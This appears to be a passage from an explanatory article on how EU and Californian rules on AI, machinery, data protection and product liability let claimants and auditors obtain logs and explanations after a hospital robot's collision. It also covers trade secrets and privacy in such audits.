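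The new requirements will cover only high-risk systems. A machine's AI is high-risk under the Act only if the machine needs an independent assessment before sale, and the Machinery Regulation requires a special assessment of machine learning when it is self-evolving and ensures a safety function. Whether the hospital robot's policy will have to keep these logs in 2028 therefore depends on whether it is self-evolving and ensures a safety function. In the meantime, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the existing safety requirements apply, although harmonised machinery standards on AI are not yet available.

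Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes using the output of a high-risk system in Annex III. An example is a warehouse manager dismissing a worker because of a software rating based partly on robots' records of the worker's picking speed. A robot's failure to brake isn't covered. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so the worker probably can't rely on the right before December 2027.

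The explanation would have to cover the manager's decision as well as the software's part in it. Article 86 therefore requires the most socio-technical explanation of any of these rules, though it applies to very few things that robots do.

### Whether a formula is an explanation

The EU's highest court has considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically rated her credit as poor. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that rating. According to a summary on cdbf.ch, a Swiss banking-law site, Vienna's administrative court thought she was entitled to the data used and the mathematical formula behind her score, among other things.

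On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let the person "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

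The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one about the user's frustration in the memory exercise. The ruling therefore requires technical content in a form the customer can understand, and it supports the objection that publishing a model's weights doesn't explain anything to the person the model affected.

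The ruling interprets Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. That provision concerns solely automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It would plausibly cover a security robot that recognises a visitor's face and refuses entry, or a dispensing robot that withholds a patient's medicine because of a risk score. The collision is much harder to bring under the provision, because the robot that injured the patient computed a speed and didn't assess her as an individual. Her lawyer could argue that failing to brake for her was an automated decision with a significant effect, and rulings on credit scores don't settle that question. Even if the argument failed, she could use the ordinary right of access to request the images the robot had stored of her.

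### Evidence for an injured claimant

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, is the rule most likely to help the patient. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software, robots and cars. Under the older directive, which still governs a robot already on the ward, a claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, and has no right under EU law to the manufacturer's evidence.

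Article 9 of the new directive changes this. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an easily understandable way. The patient might therefore receive a readable account of the logs, not just raw sensor data.

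Under Article 10, a court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the alleged defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble applies the presumption about safety requirements to products that lack logging required by law, so a manufacturer that omits a required recorder may find it harder to defend itself.

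These presumptions let the patient win without an explanation. That is fair to someone who can't test a neural network, but the court might then rule without establishing whether the lidar, the camera or the speed limit caused the collision. The manufacturer has a reason to find out, because its best rebuttal would be an audit showing that the policy worked properly, though it would also choose the audit's methods.

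The directive concerns the product, so claims under it are mainly against the manufacturer. If the hospital moved the robot without testing it on the new ward, the patient would usually have to sue the hospital separately for negligence under national law. However, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and a manufacturer can easily foresee that a hospital might move a robot from one corridor to another.

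### Thirty seconds of sensor data in California

Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code requires automated vehicles to have a separate mechanism that stores the automated system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be stored in a form that can't be overwritten and kept for three years.

For a technical audit, this is better in one respect than any of the European rules above, because it specifies raw sensor data and a period of time. Thirty seconds would have covered the whole encounter in Tempe, from the first detection to the impact. The recording would show what the policy received, but the section doesn't require the model, the random numbers or the software's intermediate results. An investigator with only the recording could see that a pedestrian was visible but not find out why the car didn't brake.

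The rule also depends on a collision. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anybody, so this duty wouldn't have preserved their data.

### What an outside auditor would receive

To replay the hospital collision, an independent engineer needs the logged inputs, the exact policy and a way to run it on altered inputs, preferably in a simulator with the same speed controller. The table shows how much of this each rule would give her.

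| Rule | Who can demand something | Inputs and logs | Model | Means to re-run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | National authority | Data on safety decisions, for one year | Safety-related source code; weights only through general market surveillance law | No express duty |
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | National authority; the deployer receives instructions | Event logs, for at least six months | Source code, if other checks are not enough | No express duty |
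| GDPR, after the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling | The person whom the decision concerns | Their own data | No | No |
| Product Liability Directive | Injured claimant, through a court | Whatever relevant records the manufacturer has | If the court finds it necessary and proportionate | No express duty |
| California Vehicle Code, section 38750 | The section names nobody | At least 30 seconds of sensor data | No | No |

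An engineer hired by the patient would have to rely on the court, while one hired by the hospital would depend on the hospital's contract. The Omnibus provides for outside auditors in one place, Article 75a of the amended AI Act, which lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to give access to their systems and explain them, and appoint independent experts to help. But this power applies only within the Office's competence, which mainly covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. A hospital robot regulated as machinery would probably fall outside it.

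The largest gap is that none of these rules requires a company to provide a way to re-run the policy. Under all of them, an explanation is something the company hands over, such as a log, a document or a description. Without a working copy of the policy, an auditor can't check whether the robot would have stopped if the lidar had registered the walking frame. A short clause in the coming machinery requirements could fix this by requiring manufacturers to archive each released version of a policy and run it on inputs that an authority's auditor supplies.

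### Trade secrets

Manufacturers object that the policy is their most valuable asset. Training it may have cost millions, anyone with the weights can copy it, and an expert who audits one company's robot may work for a competitor a year later.

In the credit case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company can't simply refuse to answer by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the secret against the person's right (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025). The Machinery Regulation also requires anyone who learns secrets while carrying out their tasks under it to keep them confidential, unless disclosure is in the public interest.

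A robot's auditor could also work without seeing the weights, by sending altered recordings to a computer on the manufacturer's premises and receiving the resulting actions. She couldn't use gradient methods or attention knockouts, but she wouldn't need them to find out whether the robot would have braked.

The auditor would still have to trust that the manufacturer's computer was running the policy the robot used when it hit the patient, and not an improved one. The Machinery Regulation requires a robot to identify its installed safety software at all times. If that identification included a cryptographic fingerprint of the policy's weights, she could compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the manufacturer's computer. The regulation doesn't specify a fingerprint, but adding one would cost very little compared with training the model.

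### Privacy

The privacy objection seems stronger in a hospital. A robot that saves all its camera footage will keep images of staff, visitors and patients in their nightclothes, and an image of somebody with a walking frame reveals something about their health. Images in the ethical black box are estimated to take up 17 gigabytes an hour, so a robot working eight hours a day would accumulate about 50 terabytes in a year. The Machinery Regulation doesn't specify whether "data on the safety related decision-making process" includes camera images. If it does, the one-year rule would create a very large archive of patient images, but without them the record may not be detailed enough for a replay.

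A reasonable compromise would be to keep compact data, such as speeds and commands, for the whole year and to save full sensor data only around an incident, roughly as California's rule does. The difficulty is choosing what triggers the saving. If only contact or hard braking did, there would be no full recording of the times nurses watched the robot brush past a walking frame without reacting. Pressing the stop button should therefore trigger it too, and staff need a way to save a recording after the robot has moved on.

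Blurring faces before storage, another common suggestion, works badly for audits because it alters the input. Staff could work from a blurred copy while the hospital keeps the original encrypted for replay. A robot with a depth camera, like the one Vasquez and colleagues used to protect patients' privacy, avoids much of the problem because its policy never receives a recognisable face.

A company can also use privacy as an excuse. The patient may want the recording of her own accident released, while the company refuses, citing other people's privacy. Blurring the bystanders in her copy would address most of that concern.

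A harder conflict arises because, under the Machinery Regulation, the one-year record exists "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine conforms. This limit protects patients and staff from being monitored with the data. A manufacturer might also cite it to resist a court's disclosure order under the Product Liability Directive. The injured patient would have a strong case that a rule meant to protect people like her shouldn't keep the evidence from her, but the two texts don't settle the point, so a court may have to decide.
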